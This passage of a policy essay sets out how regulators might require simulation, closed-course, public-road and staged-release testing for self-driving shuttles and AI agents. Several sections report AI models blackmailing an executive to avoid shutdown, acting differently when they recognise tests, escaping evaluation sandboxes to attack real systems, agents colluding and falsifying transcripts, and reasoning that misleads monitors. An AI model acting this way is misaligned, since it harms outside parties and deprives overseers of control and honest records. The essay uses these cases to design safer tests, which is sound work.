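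Evidence about behaviour is more worrying. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs may have differed in other ways. Experiments that manipulate the suspected cause are stronger evidence. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites work in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

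This problem has already affected a release. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. If the law had only required the developer to commission such an evaluation, the authority would have received a contract but no finding about the model's alignment.

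Making the test more realistic helps up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares test transcripts with the institute's everyday use of the coding agent Claude Code. This separates two kinds of clues that reveal a test: those in the environment, such as an oddly empty file system, and those in the task. Developers can remove the environmental clues, but the task clues may be unavoidable, because some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks, such as guarding the controls of a power station, that nobody yet gives to models outside tests.

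Recognition can also make test results worse than real-world behaviour. A model that detects a simulation may take risks with a simulated bank account that it would not take with a real one. An assessor therefore can't assume that test results are always too favourable, and has to compare behaviour with and without recognition.

A limit such as "the model may mention being tested in at most 2% of runs" would backfire, because the easiest way to comply is to train the model not to mention it. The model would still recognise tests, but the clearest sign of that recognition would be gone. The clause should require several measurements and forbid such training: "The developer shall include tasks from earlier real use, replayed with the same tools. It shall measure test recognition from the system's statements, from direct questions and, where it has access, from internal activity, and shall report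 how behaviour differs when recognition is present, absent or suppressed. It shall not train the system to hide recognition. If behaviour differs materially, the assessor shall not accept the simulated results alone as evidence of behaviour after release."

If a vehicle manufacturer modifies the driving system to make a test possible, the EU regulation already requires it to document the change and ensure that the change does not affect the results. The shuttle company should also have to declare any code that behaves differently on a test bed, and the assessor should run some scenarios without telling the company which ones or when.

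## Requiring closed-course tests

On a closed course, testers can measure the shuttle's stopping distance with its real tyres and brakes, whereas a simulation calculates it from a model of them. The cameras also film a real object in real light. Testers can use a dummy to stage events that would be too dangerous in traffic, such as a child running out from behind a parked van.

Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 this way at the University of Michigan's Mcity track. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for a real car to drive over in a collision. Satellite positioning on the car and the platforms let them start each dummy at the right moment to produce the intended speed and distance. They attached nothing else to the car and sent it no information, so they didn't need the manufacturer's software or cooperation. An authority could run and repeat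 the same kind of test and measure the result with its own equipment.

### The EU valet-parking tests, step by step

In automated valet parking, the driver gets out at a drop-off point and the car finds a space by itself. In March 2026 the European Commission decided to lift its cap on such systems, which had been 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. It therefore added requirements and tests specific to parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h.

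One test checks that the car stops for a small person in its path. As a precondition, the car must be driving with the parking system active. The tester then carries out two steps:

1. Place the "smallest relevant object" on the car's intended path.
2. Remove it.

The car must stop before it reaches the object and continue once the path is clear. The tester uses each of these eight placements that applies to the car park:

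| Placement | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|
| On the path, at least one car length from the parking space | None, this is the basic case |
| On the path, behind a curve | The object comes into view late |
| At the top of a downward ramp | The object sits lower than the floor the car is on |
| On the flat floor after a downward ramp | The sensors tilt towards the floor |
| In the centre of a parking space | The car has to interrupt its parking manoeuvre |
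| At the bottom of an upward ramp | The ramp rises behind the object |
| On the flat floor after an upward ramp | The edge of the ramp may hide part of the object |
| Behind a curve on a ramp | The object comes into view late, and the car is tilted |

The four placements at the ends of ramps are all within a metre of the change in slope. If a ramp drops 15 cm per metre, a 40 cm tall object standing a metre down it rises only 25 cm above the level of the floor the car is driving on. A sensor that works well on a flat test track could miss it.

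Other tests check that the car doesn't set off while an object is right beside it, and that it avoids objects that move into its path. Testers also place objects that are hard to sense, such as ones that contrast weakly with the background, at random points on the path. To test how the car responds to failures, they cover a sensor, cut its data connection or interrupt the wireless link to the car park.

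The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, based on the regulation's requirements and scenarios. For example, it might require the car to stop at least 50 cm from the object in five runs out of five. The parking rules don't specify a distance or a number of runs, so two national authorities could set different criteria. Since an approval from one EU country is valid in the others, a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient authority. A drafter should at least set a minimum number of runs.

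### Who chooses the smallest object

The manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". This makes the test partly circular. If a car can't detect a crawling toddler, its manufacturer can declare a four-year-old as the smallest relevant object, and the car may pass all eight placements with a dummy of that size. A competitor that correctly declares that its car can detect toddlers gets a harder test.

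Other parts of the regulation limit the problem. The duty to avoid every collision in the direction of travel applies whatever the manufacturer has declared, and the authority can order additional tests. An authority could use these powers to reject the four-year-old, but it would have to argue the point with each manufacturer.

A drafter can keep the manufacturer's declaration and add a limit: "The test object shall represent a crawling child of twelve months, or the smallest road user that the manufacturer claims the system can detect, whichever is smaller." Manufacturers could then declare a road user smaller than the child, but declaring a larger one would not make the test easier.

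### Track tests in other EU and UN rules

In 2022, the European Commission set minimum physical tests for driverless vehicles, including several on a track. In one, a pedestrian dummy crosses the vehicle's lane at 5 km/h, sometimes near a ball or a shopping bag. In another, the vehicle turns right, across a cyclist's path. The list also includes lane keeping, other vehicles cutting in, and a stationary obstacle that becomes visible only when the vehicle ahead swerves around it.

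In one of the tests, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. Without this test, a manufacturer could do well on the others with a vehicle that brakes hard for everything, which would be dangerous for standing passengers.

The manufacturer declares the limits of its system, and the authority then chooses combinations of speed, dummy position and lane curvature. The authority must record these combinations so that others can repeat the test. Some tests with motorcycle dummies are required only if suitable standardised dummies are available, so the evidence can be incomplete when they are not.

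UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers level 2 driver assistance. For each situation, the manufacturer declares a threshold, such as the highest speed the system can handle, and a base test checks that claim. In the base test for a crossing pedestrian, a dummy moves at 5 km/h, timed so that an unbraked car would hit it within 20 cm of the centre of the car's front. Extended tests vary the dummy's size, speed and angle to check that the system doesn't "unreasonably" change how it responds.

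The authority runs each base test at least twice. If one of the two runs fails, it repeats the test once, and two successful runs are enough to pass. A system that fails one run in five has a 64% chance of succeeding in both runs and a 26% chance of failing one and succeeding in the repeat, so it would pass about 90% of the time. The authority may require more runs, and the manufacturer has to supply other evidence. This pass rule may be acceptable when a driver can step in, but it would be much too lenient for the shuttle.

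### What twenty passes show

Suppose the shuttle stops for the dummy in 20 runs out of 20. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only failure rates above about 14%, or one run in seven. The same calculation gives the limit for other numbers of runs:

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
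|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If each test takes ten minutes, including resetting the dummy, 2,995 runs of a single scenario take about 500 hours, or twelve working weeks. Liu and colleagues ran 723 test cases in simulation but had time and equipment for only ten runs on the track, in two scenarios. The Tesla passed all ten, but the researchers presented this as a demonstration of the method, not a full assessment.

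The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and represent the conditions in the claim. Twenty runs with the same dummy on the same dry afternoon provide little evidence about how the shuttle responds to pedestrians in the rain. Varying the speed, light and clothing makes the result more relevant, but the 14% then applies to the average over all the tested conditions, and the shuttle could fail much more often in one of them.

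Testers can learn more from each run by measuring how far from the dummy the shuttle stops. Twenty stops about three metres short of the dummy are better evidence of good braking than twenty stops 30 centimetres short. However, testers can't use these distances to predict whether the cameras will sometimes fail to detect the dummy. If that happens once in fifty runs, the shuttle can still stop well short of the dummy in the other 49.

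The standard should therefore require track tests to measure braking, check the simulation and catch common failures, but passing them should not count as proof that a failure is rare.

### Simplified people and familiar tests

A dummy has to look like a person to the vehicle's sensors, and UNECE refers to ISO standards for this. But dummies don't hesitate at the kerb, turn back halfway or wave the shuttle through. If the shuttle's software uses people's posture to predict where they will go, the assessor learns little about those predictions from a test with a dummy. The test also covers the case of the man in the pale coat only if someone dresses the dummy that way.

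Since the test lists are public, engineers can also tune the vehicle to them. The EU's random placement of hard-to-sense objects makes this harder. A drafter could go further and require the manufacturer to submit the final software before the authority announces the speeds, placements and clothing. The authority should also run some tests at a site where the manufacturer has not developed the vehicle, because the software may have learned features of its usual track.

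### Isolated environments for AI agents

The closest equivalent of a closed course for a software agent is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with real software and tools, such as the banking software with invented accounts. The payment agent might pay the wrong supplier or delete the payment records there without harming anyone, and testers might discover that the software fails to enforce a permission.

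These runs cost much less than runs on a track, so testers can do thousands. But as on a track, developers can tune the agent to scenarios they know in advance, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test.

Testers also use sandboxes to measure dangerous abilities. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers often switch off the commercial product's safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. This is reasonable only if the sandbox can contain the model. A model that is good at breaking into computers may also be good at getting out of a sandbox, a risk that doesn't arise when testing a shuttle on a closed track.

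### How isolation failed in 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during such exercises. The same outside partner had built all four environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

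Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have revealed the problem sooner. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic began its review only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. It found six such runs among 141,006, and later a seventh in records the first search had missed. A random sample of a few hundred runs would almost certainly have contained none of them.

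The models' behaviour was also at fault. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they had reached the real internet, and took harmful actions to complete their task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued the attack much less often.

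Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted this, partly because no exercise had included both mixed signals about whether the environment was real and a task with no permitted solution. In an exercise Anthropic has since built to do so, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the new exercise is itself a simulation.

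OpenAI's environment had passed its checks, but its agents found weaknesses nobody knew about. METR, an independent evaluator, sent researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared service. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined. The researchers relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and warn that these tools were often unreliable.

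OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this activity was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

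Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one exercise 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In this exercise, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

### Safety rules for the test site

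The EU and UN rules for vehicle tests set few requirements for the site. Testers must not endanger staff, and should avoid serious damage to the vehicle if they can get the evidence another way. UNECE adds that testers should run dangerous scenarios on a track, and the EU allows tests on public roads only if they pose no risk to others. These requirements are probably enough, because a vehicle can't do much harm outside a closed course while it is being tested on one.

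With AI agents, the testers themselves face little danger, but people who have never heard of the test can be harmed. A standard for AI tests therefore needs more detailed rules about the site, and the 2026 incidents suggest what to include:

| Rule for the site | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Check every connection before the runs begin | Anthropic and its partner did not notice the open connection |
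| Isolate agents from one another, including in shared services | OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and worked together |
| Confirm that each task has a solution | OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat on tasks they could not solve |
| Tell the agent which targets and actions it may not touch | AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations |
| Monitor every run live and stop it after a breach | Anthropic discovered the incidents weeks or months later |
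| Store the records where the agent can't change them | OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts |
| Name a person who must act on warnings | OpenAI resumed its tests despite signs of a problem |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) already includes several of these rules in its practices for outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before the real runs, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If such a claim is false, the model may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the exercise.

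Testers can easily overlook the rule on solvable tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the exercise, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Testers can't always know whether a difficult task has a solution, so they should also let the agent report that it is stuck and stop without penalty.

Live monitoring should cover the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its stated reasoning. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Staff who receive an alert also need a deadline. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

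Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic. Testing an agent that books travel, for example, requires websites that change and sometimes fail, which a copy of a few pages won't reproduce. Testers could allow access to a short list of outside services whose owners have agreed to take part, and block everything else. A test that needs the open internet should meet the stricter conditions for trials in real use.

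These practices are voluntary, and a standard could make them binding with a clause such as: "The tester shall isolate each run from outside systems and from other runs, except for connections the assessor has approved. Before each series of runs, someone who did not build the environment shall try to break that isolation. The tester shall monitor every run live, stop it after any unapproved connection, and store the records where the agent cannot access them."

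The standard should also state what happens if the site fails its check. Anthropic and OpenAI paused work after the incidents, and a developer with a release date may be tempted to skip a test when no safe site is available. The developer should delay the release until it has completed the test. If an agent gets out, the developer must report this as a result of the test, even if the tester then declares the run invalid.

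## Requiring public-road testing and other trials in real use

Public-road testing puts an unfinished product among people who never agreed to take part. A standard that requires it should specify what the developer must learn from it, how much driving is enough, and how to protect everyone else on the road.

### What only real use shows

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. That year, the city's fire department also recorded dozens of cases of these taxis getting in its way. Engineers can add cones and fire hoses to a scenario list only after somebody has encountered the problems they cause.

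Testing in real traffic also shows how people react to the vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis of California's crash reports from 2014 to 2017. In most of the collisions, another driver ran into the back of the automated car, usually while it was stationary or barely moving. The drivers behind may have expected it to pull away sooner, as a person would. A closed-course test with a robot-driven target would not reproduce that mistake, because the target follows a programme.

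Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer can therefore learn a lot from ordinary driving, as long as the vehicle does enough of it.

### How many miles without a death

If deaths occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the developer has to drive far enough for that chance to fall to 5%:

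n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

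The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough. A clause that sets a maximum death rate without a confidence level therefore lets the developer choose how much to drive.

In a footnote to its 2022 regulation, the European Commission gave 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing automated vehicles to market, based on crash data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the same formula, demonstrating that rate would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles running continuously.

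A limit on deaths per hour allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. At an average of 25 mph, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the US average. At 10 mph, which is more likely for the shuttle, it equals one death per 100 million miles. A shuttle and a taxi could therefore both meet the limit even if the shuttle killed two and a half times as many people per mile.

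These figures all apply to showing that the vehicle is probably no worse than the benchmark. A developer would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with 100 cars, to have an 80% chance of showing that a vehicle with a death rate 20% below the human rate is safer than human drivers. Around a hundred people would die in crashes during such a test, even at this lower death rate. If the vehicle's death rate were 5% below the human rate, the developer would need 215 billion miles.

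### What a shorter trial can establish

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a developer can measure them sooner. Kalra and Paddock compared the distances:

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Distance with no such event, to show a rate no higher | Distance to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million miles | 11 billion miles |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million miles | 161 million miles |
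| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million miles | 65 million miles |

The hundred cars could drive 1.6 million miles in a month, but they would have to do so without any reported crashes, including those caused by other drivers.

A drafter who borrows a benchmark also has to check whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a company testing its own fleet counts its own car each time. Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, gives the US rate for 2022 as 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look about 70% worse than them if its rate were compared with the first figure.

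Even a short trial can expose a very bad system. In simulated town traffic, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving software, crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, a 1,000-mile trial would have a 95% chance of at least one crash. The risk of such crashes is also a good reason to run simulations before road trials.

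Longer trials still fall well short of proving that a car is safe. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed that companies complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing passenger cars without one. If a car has no crashes in that distance, its crash rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles, or 18 times the human rate of 3.3. Driving those miles gives the company time to encounter a variety of situations and shows that it can run a trial, but doesn't show that the car is as safe as a human driver.

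Miles driven with a safety driver are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the driver prevents some crashes. The developer should record every intervention and replay it in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it. The standard should not limit the number of interventions, because a limit would give safety drivers a reason to hesitate.

Minor crashes and near misses can be early warnings. If the shuttle keeps braking late for cyclists, the company should stop the trial before anyone gets hurt. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths. Human drivers in the table have about 71 reported injuries for every death, and the ratio for software may be different.

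A developer can't predict deaths by multiplying its injuries by the ratio of deaths to injuries in human drivers' crashes, because driverless vehicles crash in different ways. Jang compared the types of crashes driverless vehicles had in the US from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of the driverless crashes as of the human ones, and the same was true of single-vehicle crashes by most measures. A developer should therefore report each type of crash separately and treat any new type as a warning, even if the total is falling.

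### Waymo's record in service

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars have since driven far enough to compare injuries with those from human driving with reasonable confidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, and its human crash rates are based on police-reported crashes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

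Waymo updates the comparison on its website with the same methods. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The distance is close to the 275 million miles in the zero-death calculation, but that calculation doesn't apply because people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Benchmarks usually count such crashes whoever caused them. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a separate statistical test of deaths.

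The comparison group is everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The comparison therefore shows what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but not whether they match the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules, who would have a lower crash rate than average.

Critics have pointed to Waymo's role in evaluating its own cars. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* reports that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research and that most of the underlying data comes from Waymo. Waymo replied that outside experts had reviewed the papers and that researchers can download the raw figures. The article also notes that the cars had driven little on freeways, which account for about a quarter of human driving. This objection has less force for this comparison because the human benchmark also excludes freeways, but the results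 therefore provide little evidence about freeway driving.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), finds a smaller but still large reduction. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The judgements are subjective, and the mileage figures still come from Waymo.

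The two analyses differ most in the human benchmark for San Francisco. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Much of the gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area and count only crashes reported to police. Waymo's cars do better than either figure, but a competitor with three injury crashes per million miles would pass Waymo's benchmark and fail the other. The authority should therefore set the benchmark before it sees the developer's results.

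Empty cars also make injury rates look better. About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of driverless crashes had nobody aboard. Jang measured the effect across all companies and found that someone was injured in 28% of the compared crashes involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human driver. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag deployments is just as large as its reduction in injuries. This is a good defense of Waymo's overall record, but the injury figures are still biased.

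The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than average human drivers is now strong for the cities and roads in these studies, but it can't be applied to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that US companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. A standard can close this gap by requiring every company to report miles by city, month and type of supervision.

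All this evidence came from a commercial service, so no developer could have submitted it before its first release. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether software is ready, then checks that decision against crash rates. An authority can treat the results from one city as evidence for the next, but it has to approve release in the first city on other grounds.

Delaying release may also lead to avoidable deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, who headed NHTSA in 2016, asking how many people might die while the country waited for perfect vehicles. His argument depends on the new vehicle already being safer than human drivers, which test miles can't establish before release. It therefore supports a small, closely monitored release better than a large one.

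### What failed in Tempe and San Francisco

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 70 km/h, a car can brake to a stop in a little over three seconds. But the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. When it detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a measure meant to prevent false alarms.

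The person in the driver's seat was supposed to cover such failures but was looking at a phone. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one some months earlier and supervised them poorly. It also kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving. Each protection relied on another that was missing. For example, the software was designed to wait because a person was supposed to be watching the road, but nobody had made sure that the person was doing so.

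Arizona suspended Uber's testing. When the company resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh nine months later, it put two people in each car and kept the factory-fitted braking system switched on. The Safety Board recommended that NHTSA make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA kept those assessments voluntary, but in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes. The industry wrote guidance on choosing, training and supervising safety drivers.

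The Cruise crash happened in a service without safety drivers. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

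Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but a test that ends at impact would not show when it is the wrong response. Each listed scenario should therefore continue until the vehicle has stopped safely and someone has confirmed where everyone is.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and the DMV said the company had withheld safety information. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. From July 2026, California law lets police send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, and requires the company to run a telephone line for the emergency services.

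An authority that relies on a company's account of a crash needs a way to check it. It should be able to demand the full recording, from before the first impact until the vehicle's final stop.

### Conditions for a trial on public roads

The guidance on safety drivers that followed the Tempe crash became part of SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), known as J3018. It covers prototypes at levels 3 to 5 with a trained person aboard who can take over. Among other things, it advises companies to:

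- pair new testers with experienced ones
- tell testers about any update that changes how the vehicle drives
- report unexpected behaviour accurately, so that engineers can find the cause
- let a qualified person assess any change to the software before testers make it during a drive

The last item matters because a small adjustment can invalidate what the tester has learned. If an engineer sets the shuttle to brake later for parked vans, a tester who hasn't been told may be unable to tell the new setting from a fault.

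J3018 is voluntary, and it assumes that the developer has already identified the hazards and tested its safeguards against them. The 2020 edition doesn't cover supervision from a remote centre, because SAE International thought too little was known about it. The guidance would no longer cover a shuttle company that moved its safety driver from the seat to a control room.

In Britain, BSI's PAS 1881 specifies what the safety case for a trial should cover, including the vehicle, the route and the people who run the operation. This safety case supports a narrower claim than one for general release. The company has to show that the shuttle is safe enough to test on a few named streets with its safety driver, even though it might not be safe enough without one. The government's code of practice also asks organisations to publish a shortened version of the safety case, so residents of those streets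 can find out what protects them.

Permits make such conditions binding. California has separate DMV permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment. The state can suspend any of them, as Cruise discovered. For the shuttle, a town could divide the trial into smaller steps:

| Stage | Protection | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| A person drives and the software only records what it would have done | The software controls nothing | An explanation for every dangerous decision |
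| The software drives without passengers | A trained safety driver | A replay of every intervention, with the causes fixed |
| Passengers ride on one route, in daylight | A safety driver and a low speed limit | Results for falls, near misses and late braking |
| The shuttle runs on that route without a safety driver | Remote staff and a small fleet | Injury and crash rates within limits set in advance |

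The first stage, called shadow mode, is the safest and should come early. But the software's decisions have no effect at this stage, so the company can't learn how other road users would react to them. For example, it can learn that the shuttle would have stopped for a pigeon, but not whether the driver behind would have hit the shuttle.

The town should put the conditions for stopping the trial in writing before it begins, because after a crash the company will have an incentive to argue that the crash doesn't count. A permit might read: "The developer shall test on public roads only after the assessor has accepted the simulation and closed-course results for the same conditions. It shall report all miles, interventions and crashes. It shall suspend the trial after any serious injury or any failure of supervision, and resume only with the authority's written consent." The supervision condition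 would have covered a distracted safety driver even if no crash had occurred.

### Real-world testing under Article 60 of the AI Act

The EU has a comparable but optional procedure for other AI systems. Article 60 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers run real-world tests of high-risk systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III before putting them on the market. The national authority must first approve the developer's test plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. A trial may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it once by up to six more if it explains why.

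The company that sells software for ranking job applicants could use this procedure with a real employer. It would have to register the trial, agree on responsibilities with the employer and have qualified people oversee the test. Applicants would have to give informed consent, which the procedure requires except in some law enforcement tests, and could withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company would also have to be able to reverse or disregard the software's decisions. If the software rejected someone unfairly, a recruiter could put that person back on the list, provided the employer hadn't yet filled the job.

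The company must report serious incidents. It must then fix the problem immediately or suspend the trial until it has done so.

Two of these conditions would not work on a road, because the shuttle company can't ask every pedestrian for consent and nobody can reverse a collision. Road trials therefore depend more on a safety driver and on permission from an authority that acts for the public. An agent that sends emails or moves money can meet both conditions only in part. Its user can consent, but the people it emails haven't done so, and a bank can recall only some payments.

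Article 60 doesn't set a minimum number of cases or a pass mark, so approval of the plan doesn't guarantee that the trial will produce enough evidence. The consent rule can also distort the results. Applicants who expect software to treat them unfairly may refuse to take part, and they could be the people whose applications it misjudges. The company should compare those who agreed with those who declined, as far as privacy rules allow.

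### From a limited preview to general release

Article 60 doesn't cover the release of a general-purpose model as such. Developers usually run their own trials, giving a model to selected companies or a small share of users before opening it to everyone. These trials can reveal uses nobody thought of, but their size limits what they can show about rare failures.

Suppose people use a preview of a model for 3,000 sessions without a serious failure. By the same formula as for miles, the failure rate could still be about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If the developer then releases the model to everyone and people start 100 million sessions a day, that rate would mean 100,000 serious failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the preview gives no evidence that it is.

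Releasing the model in steps limits the damage. After n sessions without a failure, the rate is probably no higher than 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many sessions, it should produce at most about 30 failures on average before the developer stops to look at the results:

| Sessions without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Sessions in the next stage | Failures still possible in that stage |
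|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 30 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 million | 10 |

The size of each step determines how many people a hidden fault can harm. Doubling the sessions instead would reduce that number from 30 to about six, but passing 100 million sessions would take 16 steps rather than five. An authority can choose the factor according to how serious the harm would be. It might accept 30 wrong restaurant bookings but probably not 30 emptied bank accounts.

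The calculation assumes that the developer notices every failure. A crash leaves a damaged car, but someone who follows bad medical advice may never find out it was bad. If people report only one serious failure in ten, the true rate could still be one in 100 after 3,000 sessions without a report. The developer should have reviewers examine a random sample of sessions, with privacy safeguards, and use the results to estimate how many failures the reports miss.

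Each stage needs a minimum length as well as a set number of sessions. At 100 million sessions a day, a popular model would complete the stage of 30 million sessions in about seven hours, before anyone could investigate a complaint. The minimum length should depend on how long the harm takes to appear. A fraudulent payment, for example, may be discovered only when the supplier asks for its money a month later.

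Early users also differ from later ones. Companies in a preview tend to have technical staff who check the output, and few of them are trying to misuse the model. The developer can add more users and more kinds of users at each stage, but it can't recruit malicious ones, so it has to rely on red-teaming to test for deliberate misuse.

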